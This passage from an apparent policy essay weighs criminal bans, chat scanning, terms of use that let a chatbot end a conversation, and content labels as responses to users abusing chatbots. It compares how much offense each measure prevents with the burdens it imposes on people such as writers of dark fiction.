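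| Criminal ban without scanning | Condemns the abuse but reaches few cases | Uneven enforcement and a risk of blackmail | Police and courts, in a few cases |
| Terms of use that let the chatbot end the conversation | Condemns the abuse and interrupts some of it | A lost conversation, now and then by mistake | Usually nobody |
| Labels on posts that show abuse | Fewer people come across it by accident | A smaller audience | Nobody |

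Terms of use do fairly well here, mainly because mistakes do little harm. Suppose a chatbot ended all 99,900 conversations that the software wrongly flags each day in the example. That would be irritating, and a novelist might lose the scene she was working on. But she could open a new chat, complain, or switch to another company, and no stranger would have read her draft. A chatbot that ends the conversation itself doesn't need a reviewer, so this measure doesn't create the witnesses that scanning does.

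Company rules can also backfire in Simpson's sense. Some people presumably learned from news coverage of Anthropic's clause that users torment chatbots. But a company's rule carries less authority than a criminal law and doesn't lead to repeated trials. A company can also drop a rule that works badly much faster than a legislature can repeal a criminal law.

The woman who read about the Replika user would find these measures rather weak, and she is right that terms of use wouldn't stop a man from abusing a chatbot. If the chatbot ends the conversation, he can start another a minute later, and another company may allow what he types. But the test is how much offense a measure prevents and what burdens it imposes, and a ban could do much better than terms of use only if the state were willing to scan everyone's chats.

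A law that required companion apps to stop role-played violence would reach services whose owners would never adopt such a rule voluntarily. It would also impose one standard on every adult who writes dark fiction with a chatbot, and they couldn't switch to a more permissive company. The state would need to show that the public's distress matters at least as much as that restriction, and the surveys so far don't measure that distress.
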